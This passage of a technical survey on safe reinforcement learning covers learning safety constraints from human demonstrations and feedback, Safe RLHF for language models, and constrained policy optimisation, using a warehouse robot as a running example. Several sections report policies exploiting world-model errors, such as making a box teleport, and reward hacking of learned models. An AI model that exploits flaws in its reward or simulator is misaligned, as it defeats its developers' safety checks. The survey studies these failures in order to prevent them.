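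They also looked for unsafe behaviour in scenes that nobody had set up. They used an image editor to add a hazard to a photograph of the robot's table, and the world model to predict what the robot would do next. In the predictions, the robot touched a human hand that was in the way when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. The researchers then recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same ways.

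This could fill a gap in the warehouse builders' recordings. They could add a child or a spilled liquid to a picture of an aisle and ask people to judge the result. However, the world model would still have to predict how the robot moves on a wet floor. The Veo-based simulator had trouble with contact between objects, particularly small ones, and sometimes made an object appear from nowhere. Its predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones. Such predictions can still be used to compare two policies if they rank them correctly, but checking a budget of 0.10 requires an accurate probability of collision.

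Choromanski and colleagues used people's judgements to evaluate finished policies rather than to teach a reward. *SafeDojo* trains policies inside a video world model, but without human judgements. One network recognises success in the predicted images, and another predicts from the current situation and the planned actions whether the robot will hit an obstacle. On the simulated tasks it trained for, the robot completed 53.25% of attempts without a collision, compared with 45.00% for the best competing method. In a further 11% of attempts, it finished the task but hit something. Those collisions alone would exceed the warehouse robot's budget. With obstacles in new positions, its lead over the best competitor shrank to 49.62% against 49.50%.

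On a real robot arm, the method completed 70% of attempts safely across five tasks, more than any alternative, though with few trials. It used no unsafe data from the real robot. But it used 1,500 trajectories from a conventional simulator for each group of simulated tasks, and half of them contained collisions. Builders without such a simulator would need another source of examples. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) also builds a reward predictor into its video model and trains it on true rewards, so it too assumes that someone can already measure success.

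Better pictures do not stop an agent from exploiting mistakes in the simulator. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot had to pick up a box. Inside its world model, the policy learned to move a hand into a lifting pose, which made the box teleport into its grasp. It also learned to pull the box towards itself from a distance. A reward model would be right to give a high score to a picture of the box in the robot's hand. The mistake was in the dynamics, so more labels for such pictures would not have corrected it.

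The researchers corrected the world model by running the exploiting policies on the real robot and training on the results. This is harmless when a hand closes on empty air, but it would be dangerous if the warehouse robot had learned to exploit a simulator in which people always step aside. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits, which is why World-VLA-Loop keeps updating its model as the policy changes. *HaWMPO* (2026) scores each imagined trajectory for how unreliable it looks and reduces the influence of false rewards on the policy.

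Theoretical results suggest that the problem will persist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is better under the true dynamics. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies, and derives a similar result for reward hacking as a special case. It also gives a "safe horizon" within which the agent can avoid a weaker form of exploitation.

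A person watching the clips can catch some of these errors, such as a teleporting box, but errors that look plausible are harder to catch. A world model trained only on dry floors may show the robot braking smoothly on a wet one, and a person would correctly label that clip as safe. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), another survey, describes such rare, safety-critical situations as a core challenge, because a world model is limited by the range of its training data.

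## Learning the safety constraints from people

A reward model can only trade off danger against success, whereas a separate safety constraint can carry over from one task to the next. People's behavior reveals such constraints even if nobody has written them down. Drivers at an intersection have different destinations and preferred speeds, but they all keep their distance from other cars, so recordings of many drivers contain information about the shared rules even if nobody knows what each driver wanted.

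Lindner and colleagues built CoCoRL (convex constraint learning for reinforcement learning) on this observation. The method needs recordings from several demonstrators who respect the same unknown constraints while pursuing different, unknown rewards.

### Demonstrations as points

CoCoRL describes each policy by its expected totals of a few *features*, which are measurable properties of a step, such as whether the robot is near a person:

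$$\mathbf f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf f(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

It assumes that every hidden cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights $\phi$, so a policy's expected cost is $V_c^\pi = \phi^\top \mathbf f(\pi)$. Suppose two demonstrators with policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ both stay within an unknown budget $d$. A robot that follows $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise then has an expected cost of

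$$\lambda V_c^{\pi_1} + (1-\lambda) V_c^{\pi_2} \le d .$$

Every mixture of safe policies is therefore safe, whatever $\phi$ and $d$ are. The feature totals of all mixtures form the *convex hull* of the demonstrators' points. With two features and three demonstrators, the hull is a triangle.

Let $x$ be the expected number of steps per delivery that the warehouse robot spends within a metre of a person, and $y$ the expected number it spends at high speed. Three people, A, B and C, each steer the robot through many deliveries. Each person's values of $x$ and $y$ give a point $(x, y)$, and the three points are the corners of the triangle defined by $x \ge 1$, $y \ge 1$ and $3x + 4y \le 19$.

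| Policy | Steps near people, $x$ | Fast steps, $y$ | $3x+4y$ | Inside the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator A | 1 | 1 | 7 | Yes, a corner |
| Demonstrator B | 5 | 1 | 19 | Yes, a corner |
| Demonstrator C | 1 | 4 | 19 | Yes, a corner |
| New policy D | 3 | 2 | 17 | Yes |
| New policy E | 4 | 3 | 24 | No |
| New policy F | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

By the safety theorem, any policy whose totals lie inside the hull satisfies all the hidden constraints. Policy D has the same totals as a mixture of one sixth A, one half B and one third C, but it can behave differently from all three, for example by delivering to a part of the warehouse where none of them ever went. For a new task, the builders add the three inequalities as constraints, which makes the task an ordinary CMDP, and look for the policy with the highest reward.

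Policy E is safe if the real rules allow six steps near people and five fast steps, but unsafe if the real rule is $3x + 4y \le 19$. The recordings fit both possibilities. Lindner and colleagues prove that for every policy outside the hull, there are some constraints and rewards under which all the demonstrators acted optimally and the policy is unsafe. The hull is therefore the largest set of policies that anyone can certify as safe from the demonstrations alone.

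The triangle also excludes F, which never goes near people and never drives fast. CoCoRL doesn't assume that either feature is harmful, so it has to allow for a rule that requires at least one step of each. Builders who know that more of a feature never makes a delivery safer can add every policy whose totals are no higher than those of some policy in the triangle, which brings in F but not E.

Safe demonstrations are enough for safety, but achieving the best possible return also requires the hull to grow to include the best safe policy for each new task. Lindner and colleagues prove that it eventually does if the demonstrators are optimal for their own rewards, or at least prefer better policies, and if new tasks' rewards follow the same distribution as the demonstrators'. Their proof for optimal demonstrators also assumes that the rewards are weighted sums of the features.

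Demonstrations from optimal demonstrators also give some information about what is forbidden. If a policy would have given a demonstrator a higher return than the chosen policy under every reward that could explain the choice, it must break a constraint. Otherwise, the demonstrator would have used it. The natural policies to ask people about are those this test leaves undecided.

### Why an inferred reward is not enough

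*Inverse reinforcement learning* finds a reward function under which the demonstrations are optimal. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers constraints, usually by assuming that the reward is known and that demonstrators sacrifice it only to satisfy a constraint. If a driver who only wants to arrive quickly takes a detour, something on the direct route is probably forbidden. But if the driver's reward is unknown, the driver may just prefer the longer route.

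According to Lindner and colleagues, Scobee and Sastry's 2020 work and the larger-scale methods that followed assumed known rewards. A method by Chou and colleagues allowed some uncertainty about the rewards but required known dynamics. CoCoRL doesn't have to determine why the demonstrators avoided other behavior, because its hull depends only on what they did.

Lindner and colleagues also prove that a policy that is optimal under an inferred reward can be unsafe. Suppose the robot can use two aisles, and each may carry at most half of its deliveries. Only a policy that picks each aisle with equal probability satisfies both limits. For this policy to be optimal, an inferred reward has to value the two aisles equally. Always using the left aisle is then also optimal, even though it breaks the left aisle's limit. A fixed penalty has the same weakness when the best policy must randomise.

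In the same example, no single penalty can be shared by all the demonstrators, even if their rewards are known. One demonstrator values both aisles equally, so the penalty must be the same in both. But another earns 1 more in the right aisle, so the penalty there must be larger by 1. These proofs show only that inverse reinforcement learning fails in some problems. Experiments are needed to measure how often it fails in practice.

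### Grid worlds and an intersection

The first tests used 10 by 10 grids with 20 goals and limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells. CoCoRL returned safe policies in every setting and approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the three versions of inverse reinforcement learning was reliably safe, not even the one that received the demonstrators' true rewards. Another baseline stored the demonstrators' exact policies and reused whichever was best for the new task. It matched CoCoRL when only the goals changed, but became unsafe when the dynamics changed. The demonstrators had learned in a grid where one action in five was random, and their policies had different effects once actions became reliable.

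Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in a driving simulator with hidden constraints on speeding, tailgating, collisions and leaving the road. They generated demonstrations by optimising driving controllers for different rewards. CoCoRL learned constraints from cars that only turned left or right, and these constraints kept a car safe when it went straight on. Constraints learned in traffic with defensive drivers also worked among aggressive ones. CoCoRL achieved a high return with about 200 demonstrations. When the convex hull of the demonstrations was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it, so the car waited in front of the intersection and received no reward.

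Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, which also lowered the reward, but it ignored speed limits and safe distances. It broke the constraints much more often on the new task, probably because the learned penalty was no longer the right size relative to the new reward. This supports learning constraints separately from the reward.

CoCoRL had less to learn in the driving test than in the general problem because Lindner and colleagues gave it exactly four features, one for each hidden constraint. For example, it had to infer how much speeding the demonstrators tolerated, but it didn't have to discover that speeding mattered. Lindner and colleagues write that a longer list of features also works but needs more varied demonstrations.

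### Where the hull can mislead

A missing feature can make the theorem's conclusion false. Suppose one demonstrator drives fast for ten steps of each delivery, but only in empty aisles, and another spends ten steps near people, but always drives slowly. The midpoint between them has five fast steps and five steps near people. A new policy with these totals could do all its fast driving right next to people, and the hull would still contain it. The danger comes from doing both at once, so the true cost is not a weighted sum of the two features. Adding a third feature for fast steps near people solves this problem, but someone has to think of including it. In a finite problem, counting every action in every state as a separate feature removes the need to guess which features matter, but this gives 500 features even in the small grid world.

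An unsafe demonstrator extends the hull to include unsafe behavior. If the robot's reward is also a weighted sum of the features, some corner of the hull is always optimal, and that corner may well be a reckless demonstrator's. Such people are hard to detect from a few recordings. A driver who causes a collision in 16% of deliveries, well above the robot's budget of 0.10, still has a 17% chance of recording ten deliveries without one.

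Even with safe demonstrators, the builders have to estimate the points from recordings. If the hidden cost of a delivery lies between 0 and 1, a standard statistical bound requires about 20,500 deliveries from each of the three demonstrators to keep every error in expected cost below 0.01 with 95% confidence. Lindner and colleagues also describe a stricter region, which contains only the points that stay in the hull for every possible position of the true corners within their error bounds. This region restores exact safety with high probability, but it can be empty when there is little data.

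The number of corners grows quickly with the number of features. If the true safe region has $N$ corners and the demonstrators are optimal, the convergence theorem limits the probability of losing any return on a new task to $\delta$ after

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-\delta/N)}$$

demonstrations. A region with 20 flat sides has 20 corners if there are two features, but up to 170 with four features and 4,004 with ten. For $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem then requires about 2,400, 27,600 and 900,000 demonstrations. These are worst-case figures, and the driving test needed far fewer. For imperfect demonstrators, the corresponding bound can exceed $10^{18}$ with only four features. Its proof also treats a probability density as a probability. If policies can vary continuously, such demonstrators may come close to a corner but will almost never hit it exactly, so one should expect the loss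 to shrink rather than disappear after a finite number of demonstrations.

Finally, the theorem covers only the robot's final policy, not the search for it. To find out whether a new policy lies in the hull, the robot must either run it or predict its feature totals with a dynamics model. Lindner and colleagues ran candidate policies in the simulator, where breaking a constraint did no harm.

### Asking about single actions

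A person who cannot demonstrate a task may still be able to say whether an action is safe. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, which requests such labels between episodes, so nobody has to watch the agent in real time. The dynamics and the safety rule are unknown, but the agent observes its reward. SABRE also needs a policy known to be safe and a set of candidate safety rules that includes the correct one.

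Suppose a robot may pass a person at up to some unknown speed, and each candidate rule sets a different limit. People have labelled 0.5 metres per second as safe and 1.5 as unsafe. The rules that fit these labels differ on the speeds in between, so SABRE forbids those speeds for now. It then rewards the robot for reaching states where the remaining rules differ on whether some action is safe, while allowing only policies that are safe under all of them. After the episode, a person labels the disputed actions in the states the robot visited. The robot doesn't have to take an action to have it labelled. Once the robot can reach few states with disputed actions, SABRE optimises the real reward.

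If the correct rule is among the candidates and the labels contain no errors, the agent never takes an unsafe action during training or afterwards. This guarantee is certain, but the agent achieves a near-optimal return only with high probability. The number of labels grows logarithmically as the target error shrinks, roughly because a good question can halve the range of disputed speeds. Reducing the target error from 0.1 to 0.01 about doubles the bound on the number of labels but increases the number of episodes at least tenfold.

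The main practical obstacle is the number of episodes needed. For the toy warehouse with 100 states, 5 actions and 20 steps per delivery, the bound for a target error of 0.1 is about $10^{21}$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. In an experiment with 21 hidden states and five steps per episode, SABRE came close to the optimal return within 7,000 episodes. It took no unsafe actions and requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. But Bennett and colleagues designed the environment so that the correct rule was among the candidates. If the safe speed for the warehouse robot also depended on whether the person was a child, and no candidate rule allowed for this, the guarantee would no longer apply.

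### Asking about whole deliveries

Labelling single actions is tedious, and it is often easier to watch a delivery and say whether anything dangerous happened. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents RLSF, a method for this kind of feedback. The reward and the budget are known, the dynamics are unknown, and each state-action pair has an unknown cost of 0 or 1. A person labels a stretch of behaviour as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step.

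RLSF passes each label on to every step in the stretch. If a step occurs more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones, it gets a cost of 1. An unsafe step can never occur in a stretch correctly labelled safe, so the learned cost may mark harmless steps as unsafe but never the reverse. Chirra and colleagues conclude that any policy that stays within the budget under the learned cost also does so under the true cost. This holds only if the feedback covers every state-action pair and the learned cost fits the labels perfectly, which a neural network does not guarantee.

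RLSF can become too cautious when people label whole recordings. Suppose every delivery begins in the same loading bay, and 60 of 100 deliveries contain something dangerous. The bay then appears in 60 unsafe recordings and 40 safe ones, so RLSF classifies the bay itself as unsafe. For this reason, Chirra and colleagues used labels for single steps in their driving tests, where untrained policies were highly unsafe. They also used single-step labels in navigation tasks where the agent touched small obstacles only briefly.

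In 7 of 11 simulated tasks, RLSF achieved at least about 80% of the return of the best run of a standard algorithm that knew the true cost. To save people's time, it requested feedback only on trajectories that contained enough unfamiliar states. The learned cost also transferred between robots. Chirra and colleagues used the cost learned with a simple point-shaped robot to train a four-legged one on the same navigation task. The four-legged robot earned a return of 1.20 at a cost of 37.3, within the budget of 40. Training with the true cost gave a return of 1.45 at a cost of 40.9, just over the budget.

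A script that knew the true cost provided all the labels, so the results don't show how well RLSF handles human mistakes. RLSF also has to run unsafe policies before anyone can label them. Its guarantee applies to the learned policy and, unlike SABRE's, does not cover training.

### Separate models for language

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constraints to language models, where neither helpfulness nor harm has a formula. Annotators compared answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

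The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons train a cost model. Both use the *Bradley-Terry model*, the standard formula for comparisons, which DROPJ applies to imagined clips. In the cost model, the higher an answer's cost, the more likely it is to count as the more harmful of the two. Because the formula determines only differences between costs, Dai and colleagues set a zero point by treating each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer of cost 0. Unsafe answers should then have positive costs and safe ones negative costs. Training maximises the predicted reward while adjusting a penalty to keep the average cost below a chosen level.

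Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0, but replaced this with a limit on the average cost because it was easier to optimise. With a limit on the average, harmless answers can compensate for harmful ones.

After three rounds of training on a small model, Alpaca-7B, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model much more helpful. Annotators agreed in 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The adjustable penalty did better than each of seven fixed weightings of helpfulness against harm. The cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in later rounds, when the prompts included new attacks that researchers had devised to provoke harmful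 answers.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) later argued that comparisons force the cost model to give one of two harmless answers a higher cost, and that the model penalises certain terms regardless of context. In two examples, the original model scored safe answers at 0.80 and 0.70, which counted as unsafe, while a new model trained on labels scored them at 0.05 and 0.35. However, Dai and colleagues had found that using the output of a plain safety classifier reduced harm much less than their combination of labels and comparisons. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended the approach to models that also process images and reported a better balance of helpfulness and safety than ordinary training on human feedback.

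Some of the evidence for these successors is circular. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) used the published cost model of Dai and colleagues both to train a language model and to evaluate it. If training exploits an error in the cost model, the evaluation cannot detect it.

### From single answers to long tasks

*Safe RLHF* treats each answer as one decision with no later consequences, so it has no dynamics to learn. Dai and colleagues left longer conversations to future work. A robot's decisions determine what it faces next, and small errors in the cost model add up. If the model underestimates the expected cost by 0.005 at each of 20 steps, its total is too low by 0.10, which is the warehouse robot's entire budget. The robot's policy may also lead it into situations that nobody has labelled, where the cost model is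 less reliable.

Comparisons cause a further problem because a constraint on expected cost depends on the size of each cost, while comparisons mainly reveal the order. Suppose nine episodes cost 10 each and one costs 200. The average is 29, over a budget of 20. A model that estimates the bad episode's cost at 40 still ranks and classifies all ten episodes correctly, but its average is 13, which is within the budget. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that this happens often in control tasks, because one collision tends to lead to others and produces a few very costly episodes.

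Their method, PbCRL, learns both the cost and the budget from comparisons and safety labels, while the reward is known and the dynamics are not. It shifts the learned costs so that the budget lies at zero. In the ordinary model, a trajectory with learned cost $\hat C$ is unsafe with probability $1/(1+\exp(-\hat C))$. PbCRL replaces this with

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(g-\hat C)},$$

where $g > 0$ is the width of a "dead zone". With $g = 1$, the model has to give an unsafe trajectory a cost of about 3.2 instead of 2.2 to reach a probability of 0.9. This pushes the costs of unsafe trajectories upwards and raises the average.

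On a navigation task with a budget of 20, the deployed policies compared as follows.

| Source of the cost | Return | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| True cost function | 23.5 | 20.7 |
| PbCRL | 23.4 | 18.5 |
| Comparisons without a dead zone, adapted from *Safe RLHF* | 24.3 | 27.0 |
| RLSF | 5.8 | 8.2 |

The results match the argument that plain comparisons underestimate risk. RLSF's low return is probably due to the length of the labelled stretches, since Chirra and colleagues got good results on a similar task with labels for single steps. Li, Ruan and Geng prove that the dead zone raises the learned costs of unsafe trajectories, but not by the right amount. In their tests, a dead zone of width 2 made the policy too cautious. PbCRL therefore adjusts the width during training until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the share people report. The method assumes that people make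 no mistakes.

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, consider the case where the reward, the cost and the dynamics are all unknown. Their method, PreSa, uses a fixed set of recordings, comparisons of how well the agent did the task, and a safety label for each recorded stretch. It trains the policy directly to make the preferred behaviour more likely, subject to a constraint that safe stretches become more likely and unsafe ones less likely. This avoids learning separate reward and cost models, whose errors could add up.

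Across three groups of simulated tasks, PreSa's average cost ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 times the budget, compared with 1.28 to 1.71 times for an adapted version of *Safe RLHF*. PreSa also earned less reward on average than the adapted *Safe RLHF* in all three groups, and it still exceeded the budget in some tasks, by up to 96% among those reported.

Gong and colleagues then used feedback from real people on two simulated driving tasks. People judged 85% of PreSa's behaviour to be safe, compared with 63% for the adapted *Safe RLHF* and 77% for a policy trained on a single overall preference. The comparison used 30 trajectories per method and task. The result supports asking people about safety separately, but if the other 15% were collisions, PreSa would exceed the warehouse robot's budget.

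They also prove that a policy's safety score on the recordings is close to its score on new data from the same source. They take this to mean that the policy will remain safe after deployment. But the theorem doesn't cover data generated by the learned policy, which may behave quite differently from the source of the recordings, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on the deployed policy's collisions.

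### When reward, cost and dynamics are all unknown

| Method | What people provide | Reward | Cost | Dynamics | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoRL (Lindner and colleagues) | Safe demonstrations | Demonstrators' unknown, new task's known | Unknown | Unknown, but needed to find a new policy | Every policy in the hull is safe |
| SABRE (Bennett and colleagues) | Labels for single actions | Observed | Unknown | Unknown | No unsafe action, even in training |
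| RLSF (Chirra and colleagues) | Labels for stretches of behaviour | Known | Unknown, budget known | Unknown | Learned cost is never too low |
| *Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues) | Comparisons and safety labels | Unknown | Unknown | None to learn | No safety guarantee |
| PbCRL (Li, Ruan and Geng) | Comparisons and safety labels | Known | Unknown, budget unknown | Unknown | Training converges under the learned constraint |
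| PreSa (Gong and colleagues) | Comparisons of task success, safety labels | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Safety score on similar recordings |

None of these proofs guarantees safe behaviour when the reward, the cost and the dynamics are all unknown. The theorem by Li, Shu and colleagues on exploration with several rewards comes closer, but it requires noisy measurements of the cost and every reward at each step, which a person who labels a few recordings does not provide.

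The warehouse builders could try to combine separate results. CoCoRL's triangle supplies the explicit constraints that the exploration algorithm SWEET needs but cannot learn. An equal mixture of the three demonstrators' policies has the totals $x = 7/3$ and $y = 2$, which lie strictly inside the triangle. If the robot can reproduce those policies, it can use the mixture as a baseline policy with a safety margin. It could then explore within the triangle. Afterwards, people could teach it the reward by judging imagined deliveries, as in ReQueST.

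An error in the reward model would then lower the return but not make the policy unsafe, because the constraints don't depend on the reward. Someone would still have to extend SWEET's proof to several inequalities at once and allow for errors in the triangle's corners. An unsafe demonstrator would also enlarge the triangle, which would undermine every later step because the robot would explore and plan within it.

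## Training the policy on learned models

The builders of the warehouse robot now have a dynamics model, a reward model and a cost function, which they either wrote down or learned from people. They can compute a policy from these without moving the robot. If $\hat V$ stands for values under the learned models, the task is

$$\max_{\pi}\hat V_r^{\pi} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat V_c^{\pi}\le d .$$

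The trained policy may exceed the budget even in the model. It may also meet the budget in the model but exceed it in the warehouse, because the model is wrong.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

The *Lagrangian method* replaces the constraint with a penalty and adjusts the penalty as training goes on. At iteration $k$, it improves the policy for the objective $\hat V_r^{\pi}-\lambda_k\hat V_c^{\pi}$ and then updates the penalty, called the *multiplier*:

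$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\left(0,\;\lambda_k+K_I\left(\hat V_c^{\pi_k}-d\right)\right).$$

The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

Suppose the robot's baseline policy has an expected cost of 0.04 and a return of 4, and the short cut has an expected cost of 0.20 and a return of 10. The multiplier starts at 30, $K_I$ is 100, and the algorithm chooses the better policy at each iteration.

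| Iteration | Multiplier | Short cut's value | Baseline's value | Choice | Expected cost | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4.0 | 2.8 | Short cut | 0.20 | $30+100\times0.10=40$ |
| 2 | 40 | 2.0 | 2.4 | Baseline | 0.04 | $40-100\times0.06=34$ |
| 3 | 34 | 3.2 | 2.64 | Short cut | 0.20 | $34+100\times0.10=44$ |

From the second iteration on, the multiplier cycles through eight values, and the algorithm chooses the short cut at three of them. The average expected cost over a cycle is exactly 0.10 and the average return is 6.25, the best possible within the budget. But no single policy in the cycle achieves this. If training stops after the third iteration, the resulting policy takes the short cut.

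Neural networks change more gradually, but they oscillate too. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that the multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising until the cost is back within the budget. The multiplier is then at its highest and pushes the cost well below the budget, after which the multiplier falls until the cost rises again. They saw oscillations or slow recovery from overshooting in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. According to *ReLOAD*, very strict budgets rarely cause this problem. With a budget of 0, for instance, the multiplier can never fall.

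### PID control and the final policy

Stooke and colleagues borrowed a remedy from engineering, *PID control*, which also reacts to the current violation and to rising costs:

$$\lambda_k=\max\left(0,\;K_P\left(\hat V_c^{\pi_k}-d\right)+K_I I_k+K_D\max\left(0,\hat V_c^{\pi_k}-\hat V_c^{\pi_{k-1}}\right)\right).$$

Here $I_k$ is the running sum of past differences between the cost and the budget, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero. With $K_P=200$, a cost of 0.15 immediately adds 10 to the multiplier, and this addition disappears once the cost returns to the budget of 0.10. With $K_D=100$, a rise in cost from 0.06 to 0.09 adds 3 while the cost is still below the budget.

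In Safety Gym, the $K_P$ term damped the oscillations and allowed higher returns for the same total violation. The $K_D$ term prevented costs from overshooting. A larger $K_I$ alone also reduced the oscillations, but the multiplier then fluctuated so much that the return fell.

Later tests were less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and the plain Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On one simulated driving task, PID control had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7), but the worst 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 83, against 64. In a test in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), PID control was steady but settled on a policy far from the optimum. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general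 controller that includes both the plain and the PID rule as special cases.

PID control would not help in the table above, because one of the two extreme policies is better at every multiplier except 37.5, where they tie. Many proofs for Lagrangian methods therefore cover only a random mixture of all the policies from training, not the final policy that people usually deploy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that using the mixture requires storing every policy, and that a policy drawn from it may seriously violate the constraint.

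*Last-iterate* methods come with a proof for the final policy. Lu and colleagues use the objective

$$\hat V_r^{\pi}-\frac{\beta}{2}\max\left(0,\;\hat V_c^{\pi}-d+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)^2,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of a quadratic penalty. Squaring makes each further bit of cost more expensive than the last, so a mixture can beat both extremes. If the robot may mix its two policies, $\beta=1000$ and $\lambda$ starts at 0, the expected cost is 0.138 after the first iteration, 0.119 after the second and 0.109 after the third. It settles at the budget without oscillating, but every policy on the way exceeds the budget.

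With a finite number of states, Lu and colleagues' method requires on the order of $1/\epsilon^6$ gradient evaluations to reduce the final policy's error to $\epsilon$, so halving the error can take 64 times as many. On simulated control tasks, the method performed about as well as established methods.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, limit violations during training as well. Their algorithm starts with a tighter budget than the real one, relaxes it as the estimates improve, and damps the oscillations. They prove that the final policy converges to the optimum and that the strong regret for the constraint, which counts only violations, stays almost constant however long training lasts. The proof applies only to problems with a finite number of states, and some early policies may still exceed the budget.

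### Keeping every policy within the budget

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) is designed to prevent violations by changing the policy in small steps. It uses data from the current policy $\pi_k$ to estimate how a small change would affect the reward and the cost. It then chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that keep the estimated cost within the budget and lie inside a *trust region*, a limit on how much the action probabilities may change.

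The estimate is accurate only for small changes. If $\zeta$ is the size of the trust region and $\gamma$ a discount factor that gives less weight to later costs, the next policy's expected cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\zeta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any one state. With $\gamma=0.95$, $\zeta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_c=0.1$, the bound allows the cost to exceed the budget by 5.4, although no delivery can cost more than 1. The trust region would have to shrink to about $3.5\times10^{-8}$ to limit the excess to 0.01. "Constrained Policy Optimization" derives a stricter update that would satisfy the constraint at every step, but uses the trust region because the stricter steps would be too small to be practical.

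CPO needs a safe policy to start from, and sampling errors can still push later policies over the budget. In *Saute RL*'s driving test, CPO's average cost during training was 16.8, compared with 19.9 for an unconstrained algorithm. A successor, C-TRPO, builds the constraint into the shape of the trust region. According to *CSPO* (2026), C-TRPO switches to reducing only the cost whenever the current policy is unsafe.

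A *log barrier* makes approaching the budget increasingly unattractive. The algorithm maximises

$$\hat V_r^{\pi}+\eta\log\left(d-\hat V_c^{\pi}\right),$$

which falls without limit as the cost approaches $d$. It acts like a multiplier of $\eta/(d-\hat V_c^{\pi})$. With $\eta=0.375$, this is 6.25 for the robot's baseline policy, 37.5 at a cost of 0.09 and 375 at 0.099. The best mixture of the baseline and the short cut then has a cost of 0.09 and a return of 5.875, so the barrier gives up 0.375 of the best possible return. A smaller $\eta$ gives up less, but the policy then operates closer to the budget, where a step that is too large can cross it.

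Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, limit the step size and prove that, with high probability, every policy used during learning in the real environment satisfies the constraint. The final policy is also nearly optimal among those the network can represent. The amount of data needed grows as $1/\epsilon^6$, as with the method of Lu and colleagues, compared with about $1/\epsilon^4$ for a method that guarantees safety only on average. The robot could start from its baseline policy if the network can reproduce it. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the barrier's gradient becomes harder to estimate near the boundary.

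### Planning afresh at each step

*Model predictive control* needs no trained policy. At each step, the robot uses the dynamics model to simulate many sequences of actions and chooses the best one that meets the cost limit. It carries out only the first action, then observes where it is and plans again. The widely used algorithm PETS does this with several neural networks as its dynamics model, and typically picks one of them at random for each predicted step, according to *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026). If the networks' predictions differ, the simulated futures spread out.

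Replanning corrects errors before they build up over a whole delivery, and the builders can change the reward or the budget without retraining. But planning takes computing time at every step, and the robot can't anticipate dangers beyond its planning horizon. A robot that plans one second ahead but needs two seconds to stop will notice a person in its path too late to stop. *HopCast* (2025) notes that an uncertainty estimate of the wrong size makes such a planner too optimistic or too cautious.

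Where violations occur depends on the method and on where the training episodes take place.

| Method | Training in the learned model | Learning or acting in the real warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Lagrangian | Repeated imagined violations | Repeated real violations |
| PID control | Fewer imagined violations | Usually fewer real violations, no guarantee |
| Augmented Lagrangian (Lu and colleagues) | Imagined violations until it converges | Real violations until it converges |
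| CPO | Occasional imagined violations | Occasional real violations |
| Log barrier (Ni and Kamgarpour) | None, if the steps are small enough | None with high probability, under the theorem's assumptions |
| Model predictive control | Rejected plans stay imaginary | Real violations if the model is wrong or the horizon too short |

Constraint violations simulated in a learned model harm nobody, so developers can safely use even the plain Lagrangian method there. They still need to know how far the policy's predicted cost can be from its real cost.

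### How small errors add up

The *total variation* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose the model's predictions of the next state are never off by more than $\alpha$ in total variation. Now imagine the real robot and a simulated one starting in the same state and following the same policy. One can match their random events so that, at each step, both reach the same next state with probability at least $1-\alpha$. After $H$ steps, they have stayed together throughout with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^H$. The collision costs can differ only if the two have parted, so

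$$\left|\hat V_c^{\pi}-V_c^{\pi}\right|\le 1-(1-\alpha)^H\le H\alpha .$$

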